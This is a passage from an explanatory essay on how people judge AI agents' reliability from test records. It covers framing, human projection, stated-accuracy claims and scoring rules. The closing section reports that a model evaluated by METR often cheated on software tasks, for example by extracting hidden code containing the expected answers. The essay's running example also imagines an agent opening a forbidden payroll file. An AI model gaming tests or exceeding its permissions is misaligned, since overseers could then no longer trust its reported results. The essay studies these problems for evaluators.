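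A Bayesian who wanted the 75 pence would therefore count on success after all 12 of the mostly successful sequences and none of the others, giving a reaction of 1, far above the dice group's 0.296. However, people often choose each option about as often as they think it will pay off, even though always choosing the likelier one would earn more. Someone who judged the probabilities correctly but chose this way would have a reaction of about 0.33, close to the dice group's average. The size of the reaction therefore doesn't by itself prove that the dice group misjudged the odds, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how likely a person thought success was.

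The effect of order is better evidence of a mistake. Herold and colleagues also paired sequences with their reverses, such as FFFFFSFS and SFSFFFFF. With a fixed threshold, the two are equally good evidence about the next roll. Yet the dice group was less likely to count on success when the successes had come late, with an average reaction of −0.136. They seem to have expected failures to follow recent successes, an error called the gambler's fallacy.

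The AI and human groups had average reactions to order close to zero, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.77). The results were similar for sequences with at least four successes in a row. In the regressions, the AI group showed a slight expectation of reversal, much weaker than the dice group's.

The gambler's fallacy may also explain part of the dice group's weak reaction to the success rate, since a person who expects luck to even out has a reason to bet against a good record. An unplanned analysis gives this some support. The researchers scored participants on statistical literacy, on questions with tempting wrong answers, and on whether they endorsed fallacies about coin tosses. In the dice group, people with above-average scores reacted to the success rate much as the other two groups did, but they still expected reversals when the successes came late.

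The comparison with a Bayesian is harder for the forecasts, because nobody told participants how much forecasters differ in skill. Guessing tomorrow's share price from five days of rises and falls is probably close to tossing a coin, whoever does it. A reviewer who thought so might use a prior of Beta(50, 50), which is equivalent to having already seen 100 forecasts, half of them right. Six correct forecasts in eight would then raise the chance of another from 50% to only 52%, compared with 70% for the dice. If the forecasters were that similar, people reacted least to the dice results, which were the most informative. They could still have been right to expect success after a good run of forecasts, because a 52% chance favours it. Herold and colleagues deliberately did not assess whether people's inferences were correct.

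### Skill, chance and streaks

Psychologists have found that people interpret streaks differently depending on what they think produced them. In 1985, Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky reported that basketball fans believed in a "hot hand", the idea that a player who has just scored several times is more likely to score again, but that the players' shots showed no such pattern. This belief is the opposite of the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect a streak of chance outcomes to end. The usual explanation for both was that people expect short random sequences to look typical of randomness.

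In *The hot hand fallacy and the gambler's fallacy*, Ayton and Fischer (2004) proposed that the two beliefs come from different experiences. Human performance tends to have good and bad spells, so people learn to expect successes to continue. Many natural events are more like drawing cards from a pack without putting them back, where each red card makes the next one more likely to be black.

Ayton and Fischer asked people to predict the colours on a simulated roulette wheel. Participants expected the colours to reverse after a run, but expected their own successes and failures at predicting them to continue, although the two sequences were equally random. So people interpret a pattern according to what they think produced it. In a second experiment, people also used the pattern to guess the source, and how often a sequence alternated affected whether they attributed it to human performance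 or chance.

Perceived randomness affects people's expectations, as does human involvement. In *Randomness and inductions from streaks*, Burns and Corpus (2004) found that whether people expected a streak to continue depended on how random they thought the process was. The Psychonomic Society's *Waking sleeping numbers with your hot hand* describes later work by Fischer and Savranevski, in which people's expectations about human performance depended on which other explanation for the sequence was available.

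The dice group in the 2025 experiment behaved as this research would predict, but the other groups only partly did. If people assume that skilled performance runs in streaks, late successes should have made the human group more optimistic, but they didn't. The forecasts covered randomly chosen shares on randomly chosen days, so people may have had little reason to expect streaks.

Belief in the hot hand is not clearly a fallacy either. *Surprised by the Gambler's and Hot Hand Fallacies?* (Miller and Sanjurjo, 2016) proves that a standard way of measuring streaks is biased. For example, three tosses of a fair coin can produce eight series, six of which have at least one toss that follows a head. If we calculate the share of those tosses that are heads in each of the six series, the average share is 5/12, or 42%, when most people would expect 50%. So in a short record, a basketball player who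 scores just as often after a hit as at other times is doing better after hits than chance would predict.

A streak can be a good reason to expect another success even if no shot affects the next one. Burns (2004), in *Heuristics as beliefs and as behaviors*, argues that acting on a belief in the hot hand can be adaptive. Suppose a coach doesn't know which of two new players scores 60% of the time and which scores 40%. If one of them scores three times in a row, there is a 77% chance that player is the better one, and a 55% chance that their next shot will go in. The coach may wrongly believe the player is "hot", but passing to that player is still the right decision. A reviewer can likewise become more confident in the invoice agent after a run of clean tests without thinking that one clean test causes another.

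### Judging an AI by what people find hard

All the successes in these sequences counted equally, but tasks in a real evaluation vary in difficulty, so a reviewer has to decide which results are most informative about the agent. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people do this by asking how hard each task would be for a person. They call this habit human projection.

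Their model has two parts. In the first, a person assumes that an agent has a single level of ability, and that its chance of success rises with ability and falls with the difficulty of the task. Under this assumption, success on a hard task is strong evidence of high ability, and failure on an easy task is strong evidence of low ability. Models of school tests work in the same way. (The paper prints the inequality for failures the wrong way round, but its predictions follow from the correct version.) The second part is the projection itself:

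perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI,

where λ is between 0 and 1. At 0, the person judges difficulty from the AI's point of view, and at 1, they assume that the AI finds hard whatever people find hard.

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test. They measured how hard each question was for humans by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82% of the questions right, compared with 67% for the average adult. It failed about as often on the questions that people found easy as on those they found hard, so human difficulty was useless for predicting its answers in this experiment. Current AI models may have a different pattern.

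In one study, 911 people each answered ten questions and estimated the chance that ChatGPT had got each one right. Their estimates fell from around 90% for the easiest questions to 65% for the hardest, which was too high for easy questions and too low for hard ones. A separate group of 222 people made the same estimates about a randomly chosen human, and these fell further, from about 85% to 30%.

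The slope for ChatGPT was only about half as steep as the slope for humans, but it was almost identical to the slope among the most optimistic tenth of people judging humans. People may therefore have thought of ChatGPT as something like a very good human mathematician, though the shallower slope might also mean that they only partly projected their expectations of humans onto it.

In the next part of the experiment, participants estimated the chance that the agent had solved a hard question, saw how it had done on a different question, and then estimated again. When ChatGPT had succeeded on the question they saw, participants raised their estimates by an extra 1.6 points for every 10 points harder that question was for humans. When it had failed, they lowered their estimates by 0.8 points less for every 10 points of difficulty. Between the easiest and hardest questions used, the change in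 their estimates differed by about 13 points after a success and 5 after a failure.

The result for successes has another possible explanation. Participants always predicted performance on a hard question, and a success on one hard question may seem more relevant to another. For failures, this similarity should make a failure on a hard question more damaging than a failure on an easy one, but the researchers found the opposite. The effect of failures is therefore better evidence for projection, even though it is smaller.

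### How an easy-looking failure misleads

Suppose an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. A reviewer assumes that the agent struggles with the same tasks people do, and so expects a strong agent to solve 98% of easy tasks and 60% of hard ones, and a weak agent to solve 70% and 10%. In fact, the agent does equally well on both kinds of task, solving 90% if it is strong and 60% if it is weak. The table compares the reviewer's forecasts with the correct ones. The numbers are invented to show how the error works.

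| What the reviewer has seen | Next easy task: reviewer's forecast | Next hard task: reviewer's forecast | Either task: correct forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 84% | 35% | 75% |
| The agent fails an easy task | 72% | 13% | 66% |
| The agent solves a hard task | 94% | 53% | 78% |

After one easy failure, the reviewer thinks the agent has almost no chance on hard tasks, but it will solve about two thirds of them. The reviewer's reasoning is sound but wrongly assumes that the agent fails the way people do. A person who failed such an easy task probably would be hopeless at hard ones. The last row is more worrying for safety, because one impressive success leaves the reviewer almost certain that the agent can handle easy tasks, and someone that confident may not test it on them.

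Projection can also spread a conclusion from one kind of task to another. A person who believes in a single level of ability will infer from an AI's advantage over humans on hard tasks that it is also better on easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, with full projection, giving the AI only one of two kinds of task is never a stable choice, because what the person learns from that kind leads them to give it the other kind too or to stop using it for both. Not using the AI at all is always stable, because the person never sees evidence that they were wrong. This may partly explain the carry-over between tasks that Biswas and colleagues measured.

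An experiment with 117 people tested this prediction. For each of 60 mathematics problems, participants chose either a human or an AI to solve it, then saw whether their choice had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants then chose who would solve ten more problems of each type. The best choice was humans for the grade-school problems and the AI for the high-school ones.

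For half of the participants, the AI was called "Morgan" and had a human-like logo, and its answers appeared as if someone were typing them. For the other half, it was called a "black box" and described without reference to humans. Of the participants who used Morgan, 34% gave it every problem and 55% made the best choice, compared with 15% and 73% of those who used the black box.

The mistake made little difference here, since giving everything to the AI would solve 13.2 of the 20 problems on average and the best choice would solve 14.4. The evidence that the black-box description improved decisions is also weaker than the evidence that it reduced the share of people who handed over everything. In an earlier sample of 309 people, the description again reduced that share, but it didn't increase the share who made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think this was because many people misjudged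 which problems humans found hard, so they labelled the problems by school level in the second sample. The description also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, but it still affected their final choices after the researchers allowed for this.

Projection also affected how parents judged Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a set of answers that people have checked, so it typically fails by giving a sound answer to a different question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, an answer about where to install the seat is as useless as one about the best brand of baby food. But a person might misunderstand the question in the first way, while the second answer is much stranger.

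Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and parents-to-be five real conversations with Dewey, a parenting chatbot. The first three had useful answers and the last two had useless ones. Half of the participants saw understandable mistakes in the last two, and half saw strange ones. Other parents had rated the two kinds of mistake as equally unhelpful. Participants' estimates of how often Dewey answers correctly fell 80% further after the strange mistakes. When offered a link to either Dewey or a collection of parenting articles, 49% of those who had seen understandable mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used Dewey, but these were only about 15 and 6 people.

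It is less clear that these parents were wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that Dewey is highly accurate on average despite its odd mistakes, so abandoning it because of them may be a bad decision. But they don't rule out that strange mistakes are a worse sign than understandable ones. A chatbot that confuses car seats with baby food might be poor at matching questions to answers, which would lead to more mistakes of both kinds. Researchers would have to compare many chatbots to see whether those that make stranger mistakes are also wrong more often.

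### Mistakes or reasonable priors?

A reviewer who knows what produced a record should use that knowledge. Failure rates may vary widely among some kinds of source and hardly at all among others, and a short record deserves more weight when they vary widely. So it can be reasonable to react differently to identical results from an AI, a person and a set of dice. The reaction is a mistake when it contradicts what the reviewer has been told, as it did when the dice group expected reversals from a process with a fixed threshold.

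Dreyfuss and Raux do not call human projection an error. Most users know very little about how an AI works or what its developers trained it on, and expecting it to perform as a person would at least gives them a familiar starting point. Someone who learned about each kind of task separately would avoid false generalisations but might take much longer to discover what the AI does well. Whether projection is worth the risk depends on how closely the tasks an AI fails at match the ones people find hard, which can vary between systems and kinds of task.

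Projection therefore seems to me a defensible starting point. It is harder to defend once a reviewer has results for both easy and hard tasks, because the reviewer can then check directly whether human difficulty predicts the agent's failures. Many of the people who gave Morgan every problem could have seen that it did no better on the easy ones, if they had let it try enough of both.

These experiments measured correct answers, but the invoice agent's reviewers are worried about unauthorised actions, where judging the agent as if it were a person could mislead them in another way. Suppose the agent opens a file named "Payroll: do not open". An employee who did that would have to be careless or dishonest, so Daniel might conclude that the agent will ignore other instructions too. But the agent may have opened every file in the folder without processing their names, in which case the failure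 is weak evidence of how it treats instructions it has processed. Ruth could make the opposite mistake if the agent resisted a cunning attempt to trick it into opening the file. She would expect a person that alert to respect a plain label, so she might see no need to test whether the agent does.

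## Do wording and instructions change the judgement?

A company can try to persuade Ruth and Daniel without changing its invoice agent or the record of 50 clean tests. It might describe the tests in more flattering words, claim at the start of the safety case that the agent is extremely reliable, or tell the reviewers how to judge the record, for example by saying which failure rates are plausible. Unlike new wording, a claim or an instruction often adds information, so the question is whether people give it the weight it deserves.

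### The same rate, worded as success or failure

Much of the research on attribute framing uses consumer products. In *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, Levin and Gaeth (1988) asked people to rate ground beef labelled "75% lean" or "25% fat". People rated the "lean" beef more favourably, but tasting it narrowed the gap. Levin and Gaeth explain this with an averaging model, in which an opinion is a weighted average of the impressions from the label and the taste. For example, if the label alone shifts ratings by 2 points, it shifts them by only 0.8 points once people taste the beef and give the taste 60% of the weight. Similarly, as an AI system's record grows, a beta prior has less influence on a reviewer's estimate of its reliability.

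Wording can influence people even when they have other information. In *Framing Effects with Differential Impact*, Braun, Gaeth and Levin (1997) had people taste chocolate in realistic packaging that described it as either "80% fat-free" or "20% fat". The wording affected only women, to whom the fat content mattered more. Safety reviewers care about the failure rate more than almost anything else in a safety case, so the company's wording of that rate may influence them even when they have the rest of the document.

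Results from a drug trial look more like an evaluation record. *The effect of attribute framing on beliefs and attitudes* (2025) reports two experiments with 750 adults in total. Some read that an allergy medicine had reduced symptoms for 74 out of 100 people, and others read that 26 out of 100 had no reduction. The table shows how effective people in the first experiment thought the medicine was, on a scale from 1 to 10.

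| Medicine | Read that it helped 74 in 100 | Read that it did not help 26 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 7.0 | 4.3 |
| Well-known brand | 7.3 | 5.2 |

The wording made about four times as much difference as the brand. The researchers had expected it to matter most for the unfamiliar generic medicines, but the results did not reliably show this. Forgetting the figures can't explain much of the effect, because 88% to 97% of each group could later pick out the percentage they had read. Both texts presented the figures as an announcement by the US medicines regulator, so some readers may have inferred that the regulator would mention failures only if they were a concern.

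Wording also affects professionals' judgements. *Framing the Problem and Making Decisions* (Duchon, Dunegan and Barton, 1989) tested experienced engineers, scientists and managers who described themselves as rational decision makers. They had to decide whether to fund a research project, mainly using information about how often earlier projects had succeeded or failed. Those who saw different wordings made different decisions and perceived different levels of risk. Of these studies, this one has the participants most like safety reviewers.

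The effect in the medicine experiment was unusually large. Researchers often measure such effects with d, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. For the ratings in the table, d is about 1.5 for the generic medicines and 1.1 for the brands. The same paper cites a 2019 review of attribute framing studies in which the average effect corresponds to a d of about 0.34.

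Published averages may also be too high, because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald et al., 2021) is a meta-analysis of 146 experiments in which people made moral judgements about options described by their good or bad outcomes, such as lives saved or lost. When different people saw each wording, the average effect size (d) was 0.50, but it fell to 0.22 after a correction for publication bias. At that size, someone who read the positive wording would give a higher rating than someone who read the negative wording about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording had no effect.

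The correction for studies of success rates could be larger or smaller. *When not to accentuate the positive* (2014), an earlier meta-analysis of 107 articles on attribute framing, criticises the field for concentrating on the content of messages and lacking theory. Without a theory, it is hard to predict which descriptions will have a large effect.

It is also hard to predict how wording would affect judgements of the invoice agent's record. The people who read about beef or medicine knew the rate and only had to say how good it was, whereas Ruth and Daniel have to estimate an unknown rate. "None of 50" also doesn't show the reader an unpleasant number, as "26 out of 100" does. I expect wording to matter less for a clean record than for a mixed one, though none of these experiments tested that.

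### Wording about AI systems

A driving simulator experiment found no clear framing effect. In *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (2025), Li, Ye and colleagues asked 30 people to take 16 drives each in a simulated self-driving car. At a foggy junction, the system reported whether a pedestrian was about to cross and suggested braking or going straight on. Its reports were correct 100%, 75% or 50% of the time, depending on the group.

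Before each drive, participants read a sentence about the system's chance of success or its chance of failure. Afterwards they rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5. The table gives the adjectives used in those sentences and the average trust ratings that followed.

| Reports that were correct | Chance of success | Trust | Chance of failure | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | "absolutely high" | 4.1 | "absolutely low" | 4.0 |
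| 75% | "relatively high" | 3.3 | "relatively low" | 3.5 |
| 50% | "low" | 3.0 | "high" | 3.2 |

Overall, trust averaged 3.47 after the positive wording and 3.56 after the negative wording. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.092) and ran opposite to the usual framing effect. The wording also had no significant effect on how reliable people thought the system was or how often they followed its suggestions.

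This is weak evidence that wording doesn't matter. Li and colleagues chose the sample size to detect an effect about one and a half times the average in the 2019 review. They also treated the 480 trust ratings as independent, although only 30 people gave them, so the p-value is a rough guide. The sentences contained no numbers, so the two wordings may not have been equivalent. A reader might take a "relatively high" chance of success to mean 70% but a "relatively low" chance of failure to mean 10%.

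Participants also saw each wording eight times, which may have made the manipulation obvious. They rated each system after driving with it, so experience may have weakened the effect of the label, as with the beef. The researchers tried to keep the drives separate by telling participants that each system came from a different supplier.

A larger experiment also found that wording had no significant effect on how often people agreed with an AI. Sánchez Olszewski (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Systems*, asked 750 people to act as recruiters. An AI tool predicted each job candidate's chance of success, which some participants saw as, for instance, "80% probability of success", others as "20% probability of failure", and another group as both. The result was the same whether or not the analysis excluded people who had failed attention checks.

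Sánchez Olszewski suggests that participants were less susceptible because they also saw each candidate's grades and work experience. But the way agreement was measured could have hidden an effect. Participants agreed with the AI when they invited a candidate it rated at 50% or above, or rejected one it rated lower. If positive wording made them 10 percentage points more likely to invite any candidate, they would agree with the AI more often about candidates above the threshold and less often about those below it. With equal numbers of each, the two changes would cancel out. The experiment also tested how people judge candidates whom an AI has assessed, not how they judge the AI itself.

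Other descriptions of AI systems can also affect trust and reliance, though not always in the direction the writer intends. Strunk, Nissen and Smolnik (2025), in *The Effect of Framing AI Characteristics on Trust and Reliance*, ran an online experiment with 592 people about an AI system for choosing electricity tariffs. They gave positive or negative descriptions of the system's autonomy and its ability to learn. Describing its learning positively increased trust, which in turn increased reliance, but describing its autonomy positively reduced reliance.

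People may have worried that autonomy would leave them with less control, however positively the researchers described it. For the invoice agent, a phrase like "works without supervision" could impress one reviewer and alarm another.

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) found that, overall, people were no more likely to trust AI products described in human-like language, although the results varied with the type of product. The study asked 954 people to choose between pairs of fictional AI products. In each pair, one description used words normally applied to people, such as "know" or "decide".

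None of these four experiments gave people an AI system's test results and varied only whether the report counted successes or failures. The evidence that this kind of wording changes judgements comes from studies of how people judge beef, medicine, basketball and research budgets, so applying it to AI evaluations is an inference.

### When a claim comes before the record

Unlike a change of wording, a stated reliability can justify a change of judgement. If Ruth trusts a developer who says that the agent follows its instructions 99% of the time, she can include that statement in her prior. How many trials' worth of evidence it should count as depends on what the developer knows and how honest she thinks the developer is.

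People seem to correct some false claims about reliability more readily than others. In *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use* (2015), Barg-Walkow and Rogers had people do two tasks at once with the help of automation that was right 75% of the time. They told some participants it was 60% reliable, others 75% and others 90%. One experiment lasted two days and the other lasted four.

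At first, participants expected the reliability the researchers had told them to expect. Those told 60% underestimated the system throughout both experiments. After the first day, estimates from those told 90% did not differ significantly from the true figure. The claims had little effect on how much people used the automation, and use generally stayed the same or increased with experience.

Under Bayes' rule, the two false claims would cause equally large errors if people trusted them equally. Suppose a participant gives the claim as much weight as 40 trials, then sees 200 trials, of which 75% are successes. Someone who started at 60% would end at 72.5%, and someone who started at 90% would end at 77.5%, so both would still be off by 2.5 percentage points.

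But these results may not mean that low claims are harder to disregard, because they compare each group with the true figure. Suppose everyone underestimates automation by 5 points, perhaps because failures are memorable, and each false claim still shifts estimates 5 points toward it. The low group would be at 65% and the high group at 75%. The high group would match the true figure and seem to have forgotten the claim, when the claim was actually offsetting the underestimate. Comparing both groups with people who had heard the correct figure would help separate these explanations.

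Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, studied accuracy claims about a model that predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again. In their first experiment, 1,994 people made 40 predictions each and could revise each one after seeing the model's prediction. Before starting, some read nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it was right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on a large earlier set of data. Halfway through, everyone learned that it had been right on 80% of the cases so far.

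Before this feedback, the stated accuracy affected both how often people switched to the model's answer and how much they said they trusted it. The feedback weakened the effect but did not remove it. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct prediction had no significant effect on people's trust, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the results, though the bonus was small.

People can reasonably keep giving weight to a stated accuracy after they see feedback. The researchers had tested the models on 500 speed daters, while the feedback covered only 20 cases. Someone who knew this, started with a uniform prior and pooled the two records would change their estimate very little, from a stated 95% to 94% for one model and from a stated 60% to 61% for another.

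Pooling the records makes sense only if the earlier tests resemble the new cases, and participants had some reason to doubt that they did. A model with a true accuracy of 95% would get 16 or fewer out of 20 right only 1.6% of the time, and one with a true accuracy of 60% would get 16 or more right about 5% of the time. If the agent's record in use differed greatly from its test results, Ruth and Daniel would likewise have to decide whether the difference was due to luck or to unrepresentative tests.

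In a second experiment, Yin and colleagues varied the model's accuracy in the first half. When it was right only 55% of the time, its stated accuracy had at most a very small effect afterwards. That seems sensible, because a model that is really 95% accurate would do so badly over 20 cases only about twice in ten million attempts. When the model got everything right, the stated accuracy still had a significant effect.

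The perfect model is the closest match to the invoice agent. When a system has a clean record, a reviewer's estimate of its reliability depends heavily on their prior, which can come from a confident claim. People are also slow to learn from experience that a claim about rare failures is false. If automation described as 90% reliable is wrong a quarter of the time, users will soon notice. But if a developer says that the agent oversteps on 1 task in 10,000 and the true figure is 1 in 1,000, the agent would still have a 95% chance of passing all 50 tests, compared with 99.5% if the claim were true. A clean record would therefore hardly help Ruth and Daniel detect the exaggeration.

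A third experiment by Yin and colleagues confirmed that a model's observed accuracy affects trust regardless of its stated accuracy. An exploratory analysis suggested that people compared the model's observed accuracy with their own and trusted the model more if it had done better, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy. Safety reviewers reading about an agent's oversteps cannot make this comparison, because they have not done the 50 tasks themselves.

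Later research broadly supports the importance of both stated and observed accuracy. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) also varied the model's confidence in its predictions. This confidence affected how accurate people believed the model to be, but stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence on whether people followed the model and how much they trusted it.

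*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) reports a contrasting result. Three groups received identical advice with different statements about its accuracy. The researchers fitted a model of how people combine advice with their own first answer, and most of the model's weights were similar in all three groups. A claim about accuracy may therefore change how much people trust a system without changing how they weigh each piece of advice.

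In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) used familiar analogies to explain an AI system's accuracy figure. The analogies made the figure easier to understand but did not necessarily lead people to rely on the system more appropriately.

### Described and experienced reliability

Someone who reads that an agent fails on 1% of tasks may judge it differently from someone who watches it work. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap. Chen, Xiong and colleagues say in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust* that studies of human decision making have found the gap robustly, and that people's perceptions of a system's reliability usually differ from its actual reliability. They designed an experiment to test whether the gap appears in people's trust in automated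 phishing warnings.

Part of such a gap can arise without any error of judgement. Suppose 100 people each watch 50 runs of an agent that fails on 1% of tasks. About 61 will see no failures, about 31 will see one (a failure rate of 2%), and the rest will see more. Most will therefore have reason to think better of the agent than someone who has read the correct figure, and the others will have reason to think worse of it.

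Watching a system is also informative only if people can tell when it fails. In *How Accurate Does It Feel?*, Papenmeier, Kern and colleagues (2023) had 225 people judge the accuracy of programs that sorted customers' requests into those about laptops and those about jackets. Three of the programs were 73% accurate but made different mistakes. One misclassified easy requests, such as one for lots of pockets and a hood. Another misclassified difficult requests, and the third misclassified only requests that could have been about either product.

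People judged the program that got easy requests wrong to be the least accurate and the one that got ambiguous requests wrong to be the most accurate. Even a perfect program seemed less accurate when the set included difficult and ambiguous requests than when all the requests were easy. People were comparing the program's answers with their own, so they may have counted some correct answers as wrong. Similarly, if the invoice agent's instructions don't say whether it may open a supplier's contract to check a price, two people could watch the same runs and count different numbers of failures.

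People may learn very little from experience with an AI assistant if nobody reveals the right answers. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss five reasoning questions with an AI assistant, one at a time. The researchers prompted the assistant to argue for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, then measured how persuasive it was in the fifth. The questions were hard (students in an earlier test averaged 47%), so people could not easily check the advice themselves.

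Participants who learned the right answer after each conversation came to trust an always-correct assistant 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the always-correct one 38%. Trust tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of mistakes.

Even with feedback, people did not clearly distinguish between assistants that were closer in accuracy after four conversations. In the first experiment (123 students analysed), an assistant that had been right every time changed people's confidence more than one that had been right half the time (p = 0.026). But the two assistants did not differ significantly in how often they persuaded people to accept their answers (p = 0.086).

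The studies by Barg-Walkow and Rogers and by Yin and colleagues are consistent with this, because people in Yin's study learned how often the model had been right, and in some tasks people can notice automation's failures without being told. Daniel, however, might use the invoice agent every day for a month and never find out whether it opened a file it shouldn't have, so any claim he had heard about it at the start could go uncorrected.

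### Instructions about how to judge

None of the experiments described so far showed people an AI system's test results while varying what they were told about plausible failure rates or how testers had selected the tests. None compared people asked to describe the results with people asked to predict the next result. Calculations can still show how much such instructions should matter, and research on other judgements gives some idea of how people respond.

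Telling people which failure rates are plausible gives them a prior, so it can legitimately have a large effect on their judgement. Suppose a safety case tells Ruth that the failure rates of agents like this one are always below 1%, and she treats every rate in that range as equally plausible. After 50 clean tests, she would put the chance of 1,000 clean runs at 12%, compared with 4.9% under the ordinary uniform prior. If the safety case says the rates are always below 0.1%, her forecast rises to 63%. That claim about other agents would then raise her forecast far more than the tests did, so Ruth should ask for evidence to support it.

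People use priors researchers give them, as Howe and colleagues found with bags of chips, but they don't necessarily combine them with the evidence correctly. Explaining how a process works doesn't guarantee correct reasoning either, as the dice group in Herold and colleagues' experiment showed.

Information about how testers selected the results should also change a reviewer's judgement. Suppose one agent never oversteps and a second oversteps on 2% of tasks. The second would complete a batch of 50 tests without overstepping 36% of the time, so a clean batch favours the first agent by 2.7 to 1. Now suppose the company ran five batches and reported a clean one if there was one. The second agent would produce at least one clean batch 90% of the time, so the same report would favour the first agent by only 1.1 to 1.

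Ruth and Daniel would see the same 50 clean tests. If only Daniel learned from the safety case about the other four batches, he should be much less impressed than Ruth. Researchers could give this information to half of the participants in an experiment and check whether they discount the record enough.

The wording of the question can matter too. A reviewer asked "How often did the agent overstep?" should answer never. A reviewer with a uniform prior who is asked "How likely is the agent to overstep on its next task?" should answer 1.9%. A vaguer question, such as "What is the agent's failure rate?", could reasonably get either answer, so two reviewers might seem to disagree when they have only understood the question differently.

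A reviewer who can repeat the test results accurately may still let the wording affect their conclusions, as the readers in the medicine experiment did.

The most direct evidence that instructions can weaken framing effects comes from research on query theory. According to this theory, people choose by thinking of reasons for each option in turn, and the reasons they think of first make it harder to think of others. The wording of a choice affects which option they consider first. Researchers can test this by telling people to consider the options in a different order.

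*A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) combines the results of such experiments. Changing the order by instruction reduced the effect of framing on people's choices by more than half, from a d of 0.92 (1,680 people) to 0.39 (1,720 people). The remaining effect was still larger than the average effect in the 2019 review of attribute framing.

Drawing attention to the figure a description leaves out may also help. Sánchez Olszewski cites a 2018 study in which Kreiner and Gamliel weakened attribute framing by drawing people's attention to the complementary figure, such as the 10% failure rate implied by a 90% success rate. For a report of 50 clean tests, the complementary figure is zero failures, and pointing it out would not tell Ruth or Daniel how many failures the tests could have missed.

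## How do scoring and reporting choices shape evaluation results before anyone reads them?

Ruth and Daniel have so far taken the 50 clean tests as given, but someone had to decide what counts as clean. Suppose that in three of the 50 tests the agent tried to open the payroll file and the computer refused. If the testers counted those runs as successes because the agent never got in, the reported result would be 50 out of 50, and Ruth, using a uniform prior, would put the chance that the next run fails at 1.9%. If they counted them as failures because the agent tried, the result would be 47 out of 50 and her estimate would be 7.7%. If they discarded them, reasoning that the refusal had spoiled the test, the result would be 47 out of 47 and her estimate would be 2.0%.

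Changing the scoring rule differs from changing the wording, because nobody can work out "47 out of 50" from "50 out of 50" without seeing the logs. The first figure counts breaches and the second counts attempts, so two reviewers who read different figures ought to reach different conclusions. Either figure could mislead a reviewer who doesn't know which rule the testers used.

### Three scores for one model

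METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, met this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR summarises the results of such tests as a time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to do it, and defines the 50% time horizon as the length at which a model would succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in much less time or work on it for longer.

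*Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (METR, 2026) gives three estimates from the same set of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer.

| How METR treated the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
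|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest of the three figures puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. The highest is nearly seven working weeks. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, but based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR relied on something like a prior because the figures depended so heavily on the scoring rule.

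None of the rules is obviously right. A model that copies a hidden answer might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting the run as a success can overstate that ability, since copying an answer requires different skills from working it out. Discarding such runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. It also makes a model look better than it is if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve.

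A reviewer who wants to know whether a model follows rules needs the rate of cheating. The time horizon doesn't show that rate, because the standard rule gives a model that cheats the same score as one that tries honestly and fails. METR did report that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

The word "detected" matters too, because any cheating that METR misses counts as success. METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the flagged runs. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so wording can change the results themselves.

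OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. As with the unreported test batches described earlier, readers of such a report have to consider that it may omit findings the evaluator was not free to publish.

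### One curve, two horizons

Even when everyone agrees which runs succeeded, the headline result depends on the success rate required. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports METR's first estimates for that model, based on METR's original task set. At 50% success, the time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, the longest METR had recorded. At 80% success, it was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models, so Anthropic could truthfully have announced either a record or no progress.

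Both numbers come from a single curve, fitted to the model's passes and failures on tasks of different lengths. The formula in METR's notes on its method simplifies to

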